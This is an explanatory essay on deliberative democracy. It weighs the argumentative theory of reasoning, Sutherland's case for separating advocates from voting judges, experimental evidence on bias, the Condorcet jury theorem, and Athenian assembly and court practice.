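# Deliberative democracy and adversarial persuasion: can public reasoning find the truth?

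## What deliberative democracy promises, and how its results can be judged

Deliberative democracy is the view that political decisions are more legitimate, better or both when people exchange reasons in public as equals. Its supporters keep elections and majority votes, but hold that a vote is worth more when citizens, or their representatives, have first explained to one another why they favour a law and have answered objections. The idea is older than the modern theory, which took shape mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. Aristotle thought that ordinary citizens debating together could decide better than experts acting alone, although he preferred aristocracy. John Stuart Mill favoured government by discussion but wanted the better educated to lead it.

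The American philosopher Joshua Cohen gave an early and influential account of deliberative democracy in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). He described a group of equals who justify the terms of their association to one another by public argument. They regard their institutions as legitimate to the extent that those institutions make room for such argument. Ideally, reasons alone would lead all the members to agree. Cohen conceded that even in ideal conditions they might not agree, and would then have to vote.

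The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026, did more than any other theorist to revive the idea. In *Political Communication in Media Society*, Habermas (2006) expected a public and inclusive procedure to justify presuming that its outcomes are reasonable. This holds only if discussion brings the relevant topics and information to light, exposes claims to criticism, and leads people to accept or reject them based on the reasons they have heard. He saw the beginnings of this in ordinary conversation, where anyone who asserts something implies that they could defend it if challenged.

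Gutmann and Thompson (2004), in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, add that a decision binds everyone for the present but stays open to challenge later. They give deliberation four purposes, each a response to a source of disagreement. Because resources are scarce, deliberation is meant to give people who lose out grounds for accepting the result. It should also prompt people, whose generosity is limited, to look beyond their own interests. Where values conflict, it should encourage respect between opponents who will never agree. The fourth purpose, and the only one that bears directly on truth, is to help people correct the mistakes they make because their understanding is incomplete.

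### Persuading and evaluating

On all of these accounts, each citizen must both persuade others and evaluate arguments. Persuading means producing arguments meant to move others to a conclusion one already holds or has been assigned. Evaluating means judging how far an argument supports its conclusion, while being ready to change one's mind.

*The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (Pettit, 2024) illustrates the difference between persuading and evaluating with an example of people on a beach who decide to form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. One of them, apparently the tallest, tries to persuade the others that the tallest person should go in front. The others evaluate the argument by asking themselves whether this person really is the tallest, and whether strength or experience matters more than height. The speaker may believe the argument or may simply want to be photographed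 with the rescued swimmer. Pettit does not think such a hidden motive ruins the deliberation, since the speaker still has to appeal to something the others regard as relevant. But if the speaker openly refuses to help without getting the front place, the exchange turns into bargaining.

The people arguing on this beach are having a group discussion, in which those who will decide argue with one another. In an adversarial debate, speakers argue for and against a proposal before an audience that decides. For example, one bather could argue for tying the chain together with rope and a second against it, while the rest listen and then choose. The speakers in a debate persuade and the audience evaluates, but everyone in a discussion has to do both. According to Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier's argumentative theory of reasoning, human reasoning evolved for convincing others and for judging their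 arguments, which gives us reason to ask how well one person can do both at once.

### Two defences

Supporters defend deliberation in two ways. The legitimacy defence is that exchanging reasons makes a decision rightful whatever its content, because it treats those who must obey as people the others owe an explanation. The correctness defence, which theorists call "epistemic" (concerning knowledge), is that exchanging reasons makes the decision more likely to be right.

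A dispute over health care in Oregon in the early 1990s, which Gutmann and Thompson recount, shows how the legitimacy and correctness defences differ. To decide what Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would cover, a state commission ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit. It put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and the legislature found more money once it saw which treatments the budget would cut. On the legitimacy defence, the meetings had value even if the list did not improve, whereas on the correctness defence they had value only if it did. For evidence that it did, Gutmann and Thompson rely on the opinion of most observers. They also admit that the poor citizens whose treatment was at stake were missing from the process, which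 weakens the case on either defence. They want to keep both defences, since a procedure that regularly produced bad decisions would hardly express respect for the people living under them.

The philosopher David Estlund argues against relying on legitimacy alone. If a fair procedure is one that gives everybody an equal chance of influencing the outcome, a coin flip is as fair as a vote. Anyone who still prefers the vote must expect something more from it, which Estlund says is a tendency to get things right more often than chance would. In his theory, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a mistaken law can still be binding because its authority comes from a procedure that does reasonably well over time. Some opponents reply that an equal vote matters because it marks citizens as equals in status. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, doubt that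 this is enough, because equal status at the ballot box would be little compensation to a minority if the vote led to unjust laws against it.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore goes further than Estlund, arguing that more inclusive assemblies contain more ways of thinking about a problem and that this variety matters more than the members' average ability. She draws on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individual ones. The best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck at the same point, while in a mixed group someone can usually continue from where another person stopped. Scholars still dispute whether real citizens meet the theorem's conditions.

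Estlund and Landemore illustrate the process with the film *12 Angry Men*. One juror produces a copy of the supposedly unusual murder knife, which he bought cheaply near the court. Another grew up in a violent slum and knows how people handle such a knife. The jurors then recall marks on a witness's nose and realise that she normally wears glasses. No juror had all this information at the start, and some were bigoted or bored. The film shows well how talk could improve a verdict, but a screenwriter arranged the discussion. The film also never reveals who committed the murder, so the audience can judge the verdict only by the jurors' agreement.

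Robert Talisse, a pragmatist philosopher, reaches the correctness defence by a different argument. He argues that people who want true beliefs have reason to expose their beliefs to objections from anyone, and so have reason to want a society in which anyone can object. The argument does not require prior agreement about justice. However, it supports open discussion better than it supports any particular way of making decisions afterwards.

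All these versions face the old worry that if correct decisions matter so much, perhaps the wisest should rule. Landemore answers that the many are wiser than the few. A more modest answer is that democracy only has to decide well enough, because its other virtues, such as avoiding a hierarchy of citizens, make up for any shortfall in its decisions.

### Rawls on truth

John Rawls, whose work shaped much of this debate, was wary of the word "truth" in politics. Because citizens of a free society persistently disagree about religion and morality, Rawls argued that on fundamental political questions they owe one another public reasons, meaning considerations that all reasonable people can accept as citizens. In *Political Liberalism* he called his own conception of justice reasonable but declined to call it true.

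Estlund and Cohen both read Rawls as excluding truth from public justification, and thought he should let it back in. Such a ban would oddly prevent an official from defending limits on gatherings during an epidemic by saying that the epidemiologists' findings were true. But Rawls's text supports a milder reading. Where he set truth aside, he was mostly describing how he presented his own theory, which he hoped would also persuade people who doubt that principles of justice can be true or false. He said outright that the concept of truth applies to questions about how institutions work. He also let citizens bring religious and philosophical convictions into political argument, provided that they offered public reasons in due course. He objected to treating the truth of one's own doctrine as sufficient grounds for a law that binds everyone. On this reading, his caution about truth doesn't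 prevent anyone from checking the factual claims made in a political debate.

### What a correct answer would be

Fuerstein (2014), in *Democratic Consensus as an Essential Byproduct*, calls a political issue epistemic when it has a right answer, or at least a best one, that does not depend on what people believe or want. One of his examples is the death penalty, which involves at least four kinds of question.

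Whether a speaker's conclusion follows from the premises is a question of logic that a proof can settle. The number of people a state executed last year is a fact that can be checked. Whether homicides will rise in the five years after abolition is a forecast that can be checked once those years have passed. Even then, the result doesn't by itself show whether abolition caused any change, because nobody can observe how many homicides the state would have had if it had kept the death penalty. Whether execution violates human dignity is a contested value judgment, which neither records nor later events will settle. Fuerstein points out that people still hold one another to standards on such questions by asking what a conception of dignity would imply in other cases and whether it fits with the speaker's other commitments. These standards can expose a bad argument, but they seldom rule out every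 answer except one.

Most political decisions mix the four, and some critics think the value judgments dominate so much that it makes little sense to call a decision correct. Estlund and Landemore reply that a general scepticism about moral answers would also undermine the claim that a society ought to be democratic. Their reply supports the idea that right answers exist, but doesn't show how to recognise one. This leads to a second objection, from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, that we could check whether deliberation gets the right answers only if we already knew them, and then we would not need the deliberation.

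The obvious way around this is to test deliberation on problems with known answers and, if it does well, trust it on the others. Sean Ingham, another critic, asks what justifies moving from the first kind of problem to the second, and Estlund and Landemore concede that the existing evidence does not fully answer him. A group's success in solving a riddle through discussion is evidence that deliberation works for questions about taxation only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

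Agreement cannot serve as the test of a deliberation's results either. Fuerstein distinguishes the value of agreeing at all from the value of agreeing on the right thing. Drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road, whichever side it is. Agreement among scientists is valuable only as a sign that the evidence convinced each of them separately, so it loses that value if they agreed in order to present a united front.

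### Measures that stand in for an answer key

Researchers who study live political questions have to judge accuracy indirectly, most often by testing participants' knowledge before and after they deliberate. James Fishkin's deliberative polls, for example, survey a random sample of citizens before and after briefing, moderated discussion and questions to experts. Better-informed people are presumably more likely to be right, but a person can learn true facts and still weigh them badly. A gain in knowledge may also come from something other than the discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer concluded from citizens' forums they observed that reading and private reflection had changed people's minds more than the discussion had.

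A second measure is consistency. Niemeyer and John Dryzek look at whether people with the same underlying beliefs and values also rank the policy options alike. If their rankings differ, this suggests that some people have not worked out what their own views imply. Similar rankings are weaker evidence that the group is right, because a group can reason consistently from a false belief. Other researchers score the discussion for respect, equality and the quality of the justifications, which assesses the procedure but not the result.

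A third possibility is to judge results against expert opinion, which is reasonable where experts have a record that outsiders can check. They have no such record on value judgments. This standard also creates a problem for anyone using it to defend democracy, because citizens could match the experts but never be shown to improve on them.

A study by Michael Neblo, which Habermas cites as encouraging, illustrates what these measures can show. Neblo asked people for their opinions on issues such as affirmative action and a flat tax, had them debate in groups five weeks later, and asked them again after another five weeks. Opinions moved in one direction instead of splitting apart, and the participants became better informed and took a broader view. Habermas treats the "truth-tracking potential" of deliberation, its power to lead people to an answer because the answer is correct, as a matter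 for empirical research, and he warns that small groups offer limited support for claims about whole societies. The study also had no known correct answer on affirmative action to compare opinions with, so it could show that they became more considered but not that they became more correct.

### Voting without talking

The alternative to deliberation is to collect people's views separately and combine them. The result records what people want if the views are preferences, but if they are judgments about what is correct, the combined judgment can be more accurate than any individual's, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. For example, if three people guess that a 100-kilogram object weighs 80, 95 and 130 kilograms, their average is about 102, which is closer than any of their guesses.

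In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet proved the corresponding result for votes, known as the Condorcet jury theorem. It assumes that one of two options is correct, that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking it, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

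If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

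This gain in accuracy depends mostly on the voters being independent, meaning that, whichever option is correct, one voter's error makes another's no more or less likely. Suppose the 101 voters fall into three blocs of 34, 34 and 33, and each bloc copies a leader who is right 60% of the time. Any two blocs make a majority, so the electorate is only as accurate as three independent voters, and its accuracy drops from 98% back to 64.8%.

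Discussion threatens independence because it exposes many people to the same argument, the same mistaken fact or the same confident speaker. Voters who never meet may not be independent either, since they may read the same newspaper. Discussion can also make each person more accurate while making their errors more correlated, so the theorem alone does not show that discussion does harm. But if the 101 voters talk until they all agree, their shared view must be right about 98% of the time to match the accuracy they would have reached by voting without discussion. Experiments test which effect is larger by having people discuss their estimates before averaging them.

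Voters can choose only among the options put to them, whereas someone in a discussion may think of a better one. Landemore and Page therefore recommend discussion for solving problems, and see agreement as a sign that nobody can find a better idea. For forecasts, they recommend that people keep their well-founded disagreements and combine their separate predictions.

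## The argument that persuading and evaluating should be done by different people

The political writer Keith Sutherland thinks that forums should replace group discussion with adversarial debate, and he bases his case on the argumentative theory of reasoning. Hugo Mercier, who co-developed the theory, and Hélène Landemore use it to defend group discussion.

### What reasoning is for

Psychologists have usually assumed that people reason in order to correct their own mistaken intuitions. If that is the purpose of reasoning, it works badly. People who think about a question alone mostly look for support for the answer they already favour, a tendency called confirmation bias, and they are easily satisfied with what they find. *Natural born arguers*, a review written for education researchers, collects evidence that the bias is hard to correct. Intelligent, educated and open-minded people have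 it too, and paying people for correct answers makes no difference. Teaching people about biases can backfire, because they learn to spot them in others but not in themselves.

Sperber and Mercier concluded that reasoning must have evolved for something else. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore 2012) starts with the risks of communication. People learn a lot from what others tell them, but they would be easy to exploit if they believed everything, because any speaker may be trying to manipulate them. They therefore check how far they trust the speaker and whether the claim fits with what they already believe, an ability Sperber calls epistemic vigilance. These checks also make them reject some true claims, such as a surprising one from a stranger. If the speaker gives reasons, listeners can check the claim for themselves and don't have to rely as much on trust.

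*The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016) gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin only tells her to take line B, she may ignore him. If he adds that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to believe him about the breakdown, but she no longer has to trust his judgment about which line is best. Martin gets his message across and Sarah avoids a broken line, so natural selection could favour both giving reasons and checking them.

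The theory predicts that people will produce arguments in a biased way, because Martin cannot convince Sarah by giving her reasons to take line A. It also predicts that they will be lazy, because it takes Martin less effort to offer the first decent argument and answer the objections Sarah raises than to prepare for every objection she could raise. Laziness is important to the explanation because bias alone would not make people fail at logic problems. Every argument for a wrong answer to such a problem contains a flaw, so a biased but careful thinker would eventually notice the flaws and change the answer.

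Listeners, by contrast, should be demanding, because a poor argument might mislead them. They should also be objective enough to accept a good argument for a conclusion they dislike, since otherwise they would gain nothing from listening.

Mercier bases his predictions for different situations on whether people can answer back and how much opinions conflict, either between people or within one person's mind.

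| | Little conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking alone | People pile up reasons for the opinion they already hold | People choose whichever option they can most easily find reasons for |
| Hearing an argument without being able to reply | A weak argument meets a strong opinion, and the listener thinks of objections that nobody answers | A strong argument, or a decent one on a subject the listener has no firm view about, changes the listener's mind |
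| Discussing with others | People who agree give one another more reasons and may become more extreme | People test one another's arguments, and the best-defended opinion gains support |

Evidence for the top row includes many experiments in which simply thinking about a subject made people's attitudes towards it more extreme. For the bottom row, Mercier relies heavily on evidence from groups solving puzzles, where a member who has the right answer nearly always convinces the others.

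### Sutherland's argument

In *Why Proposers and Disposers Need to Be Kept Distinct*, Sutherland (2021) calls the people who argue "proposers" and the people who decide "disposers". His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who argue for a view look mainly for reasons that support it.
2. People judge other people's arguments more fairly than their own.
3. Once people have argued for a view, they find it harder to judge arguments about it fairly.
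4. Deliberative forums ask the same people to argue and to judge.
5. Forums should therefore give the two tasks to different people.

Sutherland takes the first two premises from the argumentative theory. The fourth describes most deliberative forums fairly well, although their members usually spend some time listening to experts. Sutherland sees these forums' reliance on rules and trained moderators as a sign that impartial discussion does not come naturally.

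The conclusion would not follow without the third premise, because someone might argue one-sidedly in the morning and still judge an opponent's case fairly in the afternoon. Sutherland moves quickly from two mental abilities to two groups of people, but one person can have both abilities and use them well, just as people can both speak and understand a language. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a forum gains more from fresh judges than it loses by keeping them quiet.

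Sutherland bases the third premise on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs clash with what they have said or done, and often remove the discomfort by changing their beliefs. He does not cite an experiment in which people argued for a view and then judged arguments about it. He quotes the political theorist Bernard Manin, who favours adversarial debate, as observing that people speaking in public share only the information that supports their position. But this observation is about what people say, so it supports the first premise and not the third.

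A Swedish team led by Thomas Strandberg published better evidence in 2018, from two experiments on political opinions. The researchers asked people where they stood on several issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants failed to correct about half of these changes. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to give reasons for them. A week later, both groups had moved towards opinions they had never expressed, and those who had given reasons had moved considerably further. Arguing for a view can therefore make people more attached to it, even when it wasn't theirs. The researchers did not test whether it also makes people worse at judging the arguments against it.

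### Mercier and Landemore's defence of discussion

Mercier and Landemore accept that speakers are biased and think discussion can make good use of that bias. When two people disagree, each looks for reasons the other has no interest in finding and has a motive to criticise the reasons the other finds.

Mercier gives the example of Sarah and Martin, who are deciding which of two flats to rent. Martin prefers the one in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah objects that hers would be longer. Martin replies that she travels to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. Neither has tried to be impartial, but both now know how the choice affects the two commutes. Landemore and Mercier (2012) call this a division of cognitive labour in a companion paper, *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*. They argue that a group does not need all the relevant information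 at the start, because its members will look for it to win their arguments.

Sutherland replies that listeners can benefit from this exchange without joining it. He quotes Mercier and Landemore as saying that exposure to debate helps people entertain different opinions "either by witnessing a debate or by being part of one". However, his quotation joins parts of two separate sentences. In the original, the phrase about witnessing a debate concerns framing effects, in which people change their answer because someone presents the same choice differently. Mercier and Landemore do say that watching a debate protects people against these effects, but they conclude that public deliberation still plays the main role in producing good results.

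One reason to think that arguing adds something to listening is that people who discuss an issue can get answers to their own objections. An advocate addressing a large audience has to guess each listener's objections, and a listener who can't ask will probably settle the point in favour of the opinion she already holds. Mercier notes that messages promoting flu vaccination have had little effect, whereas discussion with experts has significantly raised support for vaccination. These results come from separate studies, so the difference may partly reflect who was speaking and for how long.

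The other reason is that people who expect to argue prepare more carefully. Landemore and Mercier use this point against Goodin and Niemeyer's conclusion that private reflection matters more than discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their views mostly before the formal discussion. But the jurors knew throughout that they would have to discuss the issue, and they had already talked informally over lunch and tea. If no discussion had been planned, their views might have changed less while they were listening.

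Mercier and Landemore also cite control groups that received the same information as participants in deliberative polls but did not take part in the discussions. The control groups' opinions changed much less, or not at all. Mercier and Landemore concede that this shows only that discussion changes opinions, not that it improves them, and that they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the facts people learned from one another.

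Their case depends partly on how they define deliberation. They call an exchange deliberative only if people use reasoning to find and evaluate arguments both for and against a proposal. Like-minded people who talk themselves into more extreme views (group polarization) are not deliberating in this sense. The definition fits the theory, which predicts that such groups will do badly. It also means that organising a discussion does not guarantee deliberation. The definition covers Sutherland's silent listeners too, because people who weigh both sides in their heads count as deliberating internally.

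In the comments under Sutherland's post, a reader suggested that members of citizens' assemblies may arrive without strong opinions to defend, which would reduce confirmation bias. Sutherland agreed that this was plausible, but asked what discussion among the members would then add. Another reader answered that people may hear testimony without understanding it, and that discussion can correct their mistakes. Neither offered experimental evidence comparing listening with arguing.

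### Are people fairer to other people's arguments?

Both sides accept that people judge others' arguments better than their own. To test this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, had people judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as someone else's. In their first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, choosing one of five conclusions for each and writing a reason for every answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their earlier answer and a different answer from "another participant", along with a reason for it. They could keep their answer or change it.

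For one of the five problems, the researchers gave participants a false reminder of their answer and presented their real answer and reason as another person's. In the main analysis, the researchers left out the 53% of participants who later said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

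A second experiment, with 174 people, examined how people treat their own arguments as they produce them. Participants gave a quick answer to each problem, then wrote a reason for it and could change their answer. On the problem that the researchers would later alter, only 13% of those whose quick answer was right and 17% of those whose answer was wrong changed it while writing, so having to justify an answer did little to help people notice a mistake. When the researchers later presented participants' own arguments as someone else's, those who missed the switch rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

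Participants were clearly better at telling good arguments from bad when they thought someone else had written them. But the overall rejection rate of 56% may overstate how critical they were, because some may have rejected their own argument out of loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs. They rejected 66% of their bad arguments and 41% of their good ones, and this difference is better evidence, because loyalty alone would have led them to reject both equally often. Still, rejecting 41% of their good arguments means their judgment was far from reliable. The analysis also gave extra weight to people who had started out wrong, because those with the right answer were more likely to notice the switch.

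The experiments also bear on Sutherland's third premise. On the unaltered problems, participants read an argument for a different answer just after writing one for their own, yet they gave more correct answers after reading the opposing argument. Defending an answer in writing evidently did not stop people from recognising a better one. However, the experiments had no comparison group of people who hadn't written arguments, and people may find it easier to back down when solving a logic problem anonymously than after speaking in front of others.

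An older and much better-known experiment suggests that people are less fair when they care about the subject. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. All the students read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The researchers had invented both studies and varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side always had the better method. Students on both sides still rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups reported that their original views had become stronger.

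These students were judging other people's work, so the result is a problem for the claim that people evaluate arguments fairly. Mercier answers such findings by arguing that people first evaluate the evidence objectively and only then think of objections, which nobody is there to answer. On this account, the bias still comes from producing arguments. But this makes the two tasks harder to separate, since a person who looks for flaws in an unwelcome study is evaluating it and producing arguments against it at the same time. Sutherland's silent listeners would presumably do the same.

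Later researchers confirmed only part of the 1979 result. People do seem to mark down evidence they dislike, but it does not usually make them more extreme. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in the early 1990s, they also found that people gave higher ratings to evidence they agreed with. But the original researchers had asked students how much they thought their attitudes had changed. When Miller's team measured attitudes before and after the reading, they did not find that the two sides had generally moved apart. In 2020, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They found no evidence that unwelcome information pushed people further in the opposite direction.

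In Sutherland's forum, listeners would also have to judge arguments from parties or campaigners they distrust. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people received equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments, although Mercier and Sperber call the results preliminary. They also expect listeners to try harder to understand some speakers' reasons than others'.

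Choosing cleverer listeners might not help. In some studies, the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased, perhaps because they find it easier to think of objections to what they don't want to believe.

### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

In the third premise, Sutherland treats the act of arguing as the source of the trouble, but what people are trying to achieve when they argue may matter more. Tanesini (2021), in *Virtues and Vices in Public and Political Debates*, draws on a review by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues, who classified group members by two kinds of motivation: how much effort they are willing to put into understanding an issue, and whether they care mainly about their own success or about the result for everyone.

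According to the review, groups do best when their members work hard at understanding and also care about the common result. Hard-working members who care mainly about themselves produce plenty of arguments and objections, but they tend to mislead people and shut their opponents down. Cooperative members who make little effort compromise too quickly, repeat what everyone already knows and keep their disagreements to themselves.

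Matthew Fisher, Joshua Knobe, Brent Strickland and Frank Keil tested the effect of people's aims more directly. They paired people who disagreed about controversial political questions and had them discuss these online, telling some pairs to argue to win and others to argue to learn. Afterwards, those who had argued to win were more inclined to think that the question had a single objectively correct answer. This shows that the purpose of an argument can change how people see the dispute. The researchers had no correct answers to compare the participants' opinions with, so they could not tell which group came closer to the truth.

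Tanesini concludes that people can learn to argue better by cultivating a desire to learn from others. If she is right, the people who speak in a forum might also judge fairly, provided they do not treat the discussion as a contest. Mercier would agree in part, since he thinks dialogue works only if the participants share some interest in reaching an accurate answer. But he also thinks confirmation bias affects even people who sincerely want the truth, so good intentions would not make their arguments balanced.

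John Stuart Mill's view of debate also supports Sutherland. Tanesini notes that Mill thought debaters might be too committed to change their minds but that an audience could still learn from them. Advocates who want to win have a strong reason to find everything wrong with the other side's case. They also have a reason to mislead the audience, so whether listeners benefit depends on how well the opposing advocate exposes misleading claims.

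### Objections to the theory

Mercier and Sperber set out the theory at length in 2011 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published commentaries alongside it. In one commentary, the psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is for thinking and not just for arguing. People use it to imagine possibilities and work out their consequences, which is useful even when they have nobody to convince.

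Defenders of the theory reply that if reasoning were a tool for improving one's own decisions, it ought to make people especially strict with their own reasons, and it does not. Mercier and Landemore compare judging reasoning by how well people think alone to judging hands by how well people can walk on them. The reply counts against the idea that reasoning evolved only for private thought, but less against the possibility that reasoning evolved for several purposes and serves some better than others.

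Another commentator, Christopher Wolfe, pointed out that people make mistakes and show bias when they interpret and evaluate arguments as well as when they produce them. This matters more for Sutherland than for Mercier and Landemore, because silent listeners may vote on the basis of misunderstandings that someone might have corrected in a discussion.

The philosopher Pérez Zafrilla (2016), in *Is Deliberative Democracy an adaptive political theory?*, argues that the evolutionary theory of reasoning gives people the wrong motive for arguing. He thinks that if reasoning evolved because it helped people get on in a group, then they argue to protect their reputations and survive socially. In real moral deliberation, he says, people try to defend what they believe is just, even when their society disapproves. He concludes that the theory cannot support deliberative democracy, whose defenders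 judge a decision by whether it is correct or impartial, not by whether it is useful to the speaker.

This objection partly confuses why an ability evolved with what people want when they use it. For example, parental love may have evolved because it helped children survive, but parents can love their children without having survival in mind. Landemore and Mercier allow that people may sincerely seek the truth, and they judge reasoning by whether it leads to truer beliefs. However, Pérez Zafrilla draws on other work in which Mercier explains moral argument partly by people's wish to avoid looking inconsistent. Someone with that motive might give in to social pressure even when the argument is weak.

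Pérez Zafrilla also denies that producing and evaluating arguments can be as different as the theory requires. He thinks people do both using the same beliefs and values. Someone who believes a claim will naturally offer reasons for it and be suspicious of evidence against it, which he considers rational and not a bias. The experiments by Trouche and colleagues are a good reply to the first part of this objection, because participants kept the same general beliefs throughout but judged the same argument more strictly when they thought it was someone else's. His point about prior beliefs is stronger. A listener who never speaks in public still uses her convictions to decide what sounds plausible, so taking away the task of arguing would not make her neutral.

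How an ability evolved also does not settle how an institution should be designed. Eyes did not evolve for reading, but that is no reason to avoid written ballots. Mercier and Landemore acknowledge this. When they call discussion the "normal" condition for reasoning, they mean only that reasoning evolved there, and they warn against inferring that people ought to reason that way. They recommend discussion because they claim it produces better results. Sutherland likewise needs evidence that separate judges decide better, and the existence of two mental functions does not provide it. The evolution the theory describes also most likely took place in small groups where everyone both spoke and listened, which if anything makes his proposal the less natural of the two.

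### A forum that only listens and votes

The two sides make different predictions about a forum whose members hear advocates for and against a proposal and then vote without discussing it. On Sutherland's view, these members should judge the arguments more fairly than members who also argue, because they have not publicly committed themselves. Adding a round of discussion should not make the votes more accurate and might make them less so. His third premise also implies that the members who argued most would be the least willing to change their minds in response to a good argument.

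Mercier and Landemore would expect the added discussion to improve the votes, as long as the members disagreed and were willing to listen. They would still expect members of the silent forum to do well when one side has a strong argument, or when the members have no firm opinion to begin with. Discussion should help most when members hold strong opinions and the arguments are inconclusive, because without it each member would think of objections and hear no reply.

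Skilled advocates could reduce the difference by answering each other's points, and organisers could reduce it further by letting members ask questions. But the advocates would still not hear every doubt listeners had, or learn of a relevant fact that only a listener knew. To find out whether these losses outweigh the advantage of uncommitted judges, researchers would have to give two groups the same advocates and evidence on a question whose answer could be checked, and let only one group discuss it.

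## Athens: speakers who argued, citizens who voted, and modern proposals on that model

For nearly two centuries, the citizens of ancient Athens made many of their most important decisions by listening to a few speakers and then voting. People who want modern forums to work this way often cite Athens as a precedent.

The Athenian assembly was open to adult male citizens, but not to women or slaves. Bouricius (2013), in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, puts the number of eligible citizens at 30,000 to 60,000 and the capacity of the meeting place at 6,000, later perhaps 8,000. A council of 500 citizens chosen by lot prepared the agenda. Any citizen could speak, but few did. The assembly usually voted by a show of hands, and nine citizens estimated the result by eye.

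The jury courts had stricter rules. Each year the city drew a pool of 6,000 citizens over thirty, and from it drew juries that usually numbered 501, 1,001 or 1,501. Only the parties to a case and speakers whom the assembly had elected could address the jurors. After hearing both parties, the jurors voted by secret ballot, dropping bronze discs into urns. In *Rethinking Athenian Democracy*, the political theorist Daniela Cammack (2013) considers these courts, rather than the assembly, the most distinctively democratic part of the system.

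The courts could also overrule the assembly. In a procedure called the *graphe paranomon*, a citizen challenged a decree the assembly had passed, arguing that it broke the law or harmed the city. The challenger and the decree's proposer each made their case, and if the jurors sided with the challenger, the decree lapsed. Manin (2017), in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, points out that the assembly might have passed the decree without hearing anyone oppose it, whereas the court had to hear both sides.

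From the end of the fifth century BCE, the assembly no longer passed laws itself and could only ask a board of *nomothetai* (lawmakers) to consider a change. Those who proposed a new law published it in advance and defended it before the board. The Athenians elected five citizens to defend the existing law, so even a popular reform had opponents. The historian Mogens Hansen thought that considering a proposal twice could lead to better decisions and gave people time to calm down after a skilled orator had stirred them up.

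Historians disagree about who sat on these boards. Manin and Bouricius both say the city chose the members by lot, but Manin puts their number at 500 and Bouricius at 1,001. In a comment on *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025), Keith Sutherland warned that the historian Mirko Canevaro thinks this interpretation rests on a mistranslation. The question matters to Sutherland because he regards the boards as a close parallel to his own scheme.

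### The debate over Mytilene

In 427 BCE, Athens put down a revolt by Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos. The assembly voted to kill all the men and enslave the women and children, and sent a ship with the order. According to the historian Thucydides, the next day many Athenians felt that the decision was too cruel, and the authorities called a second meeting.

Cleon, who had proposed the massacre, argued that the rebels deserved it and that mercy would encourage other cities to revolt. Diodotus answered that the threat of death does not deter people who expect to succeed. He added that if Athens killed the common people along with the rebel leaders, it would lose its supporters in other cities. As Manin observes, the two speakers were trying to persuade the assembled citizens, not each other, and Thucydides called the occasion a deliberation. The citizens voted narrowly for Diodotus,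 and a second ship arrived in time to prevent the massacre, although Athens still executed the men it held most responsible.

The speeches alone cannot explain the reversal, because people had begun to change their minds before the second meeting. The debate is also an imperfect precedent for separating persuaders from judges, because Cleon and Diodotus could vote themselves and anyone in the audience could speak. Most citizens chose only to listen, whereas the rules of the courts required jurors to do so.

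Scholars also differ over whether the listeners talked among themselves. Manin thinks it reasonable to assume that they did, but he regards the opposed speeches as the main element. In *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies* (2020), Cammack studies how Greek writers from Homer to Aristotle used the verb for "deliberate". She distinguishes deliberation in one's own mind, deliberation in dialogue and a mixture of the two, and she questions the common view that deliberating in an assembly was mainly a matter of speaking. *Voting but not talking* (2015), a blog post on one of her earlier papers, describes her view that the Athenians separated presenting arguments from evaluating them, and left the evaluating to the assembly. Her evidence shows what the Greeks meant by the word better than it shows how citizens behaved in the assembly, where audiences did shout their approval or disapproval.

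### Manin's case for organised opposition

Manin did not think that Athenian practice was a reason to copy it, and he distinguished politics from a trial. The parties to a trial disagree by definition, and the judge, who has no stake in their dispute, must hear both to be impartial. In politics, citizens decide their own affairs, so a duty of impartiality cannot explain why they should hear both sides. Political proposals also don't come in opposed pairs. One person may want lower taxes while another wants better schools, and both may be possible. Organisers therefore have to create the opposition, either by having people argue for and against each proposal in turn or by limiting the debate to proposals that exclude one another.

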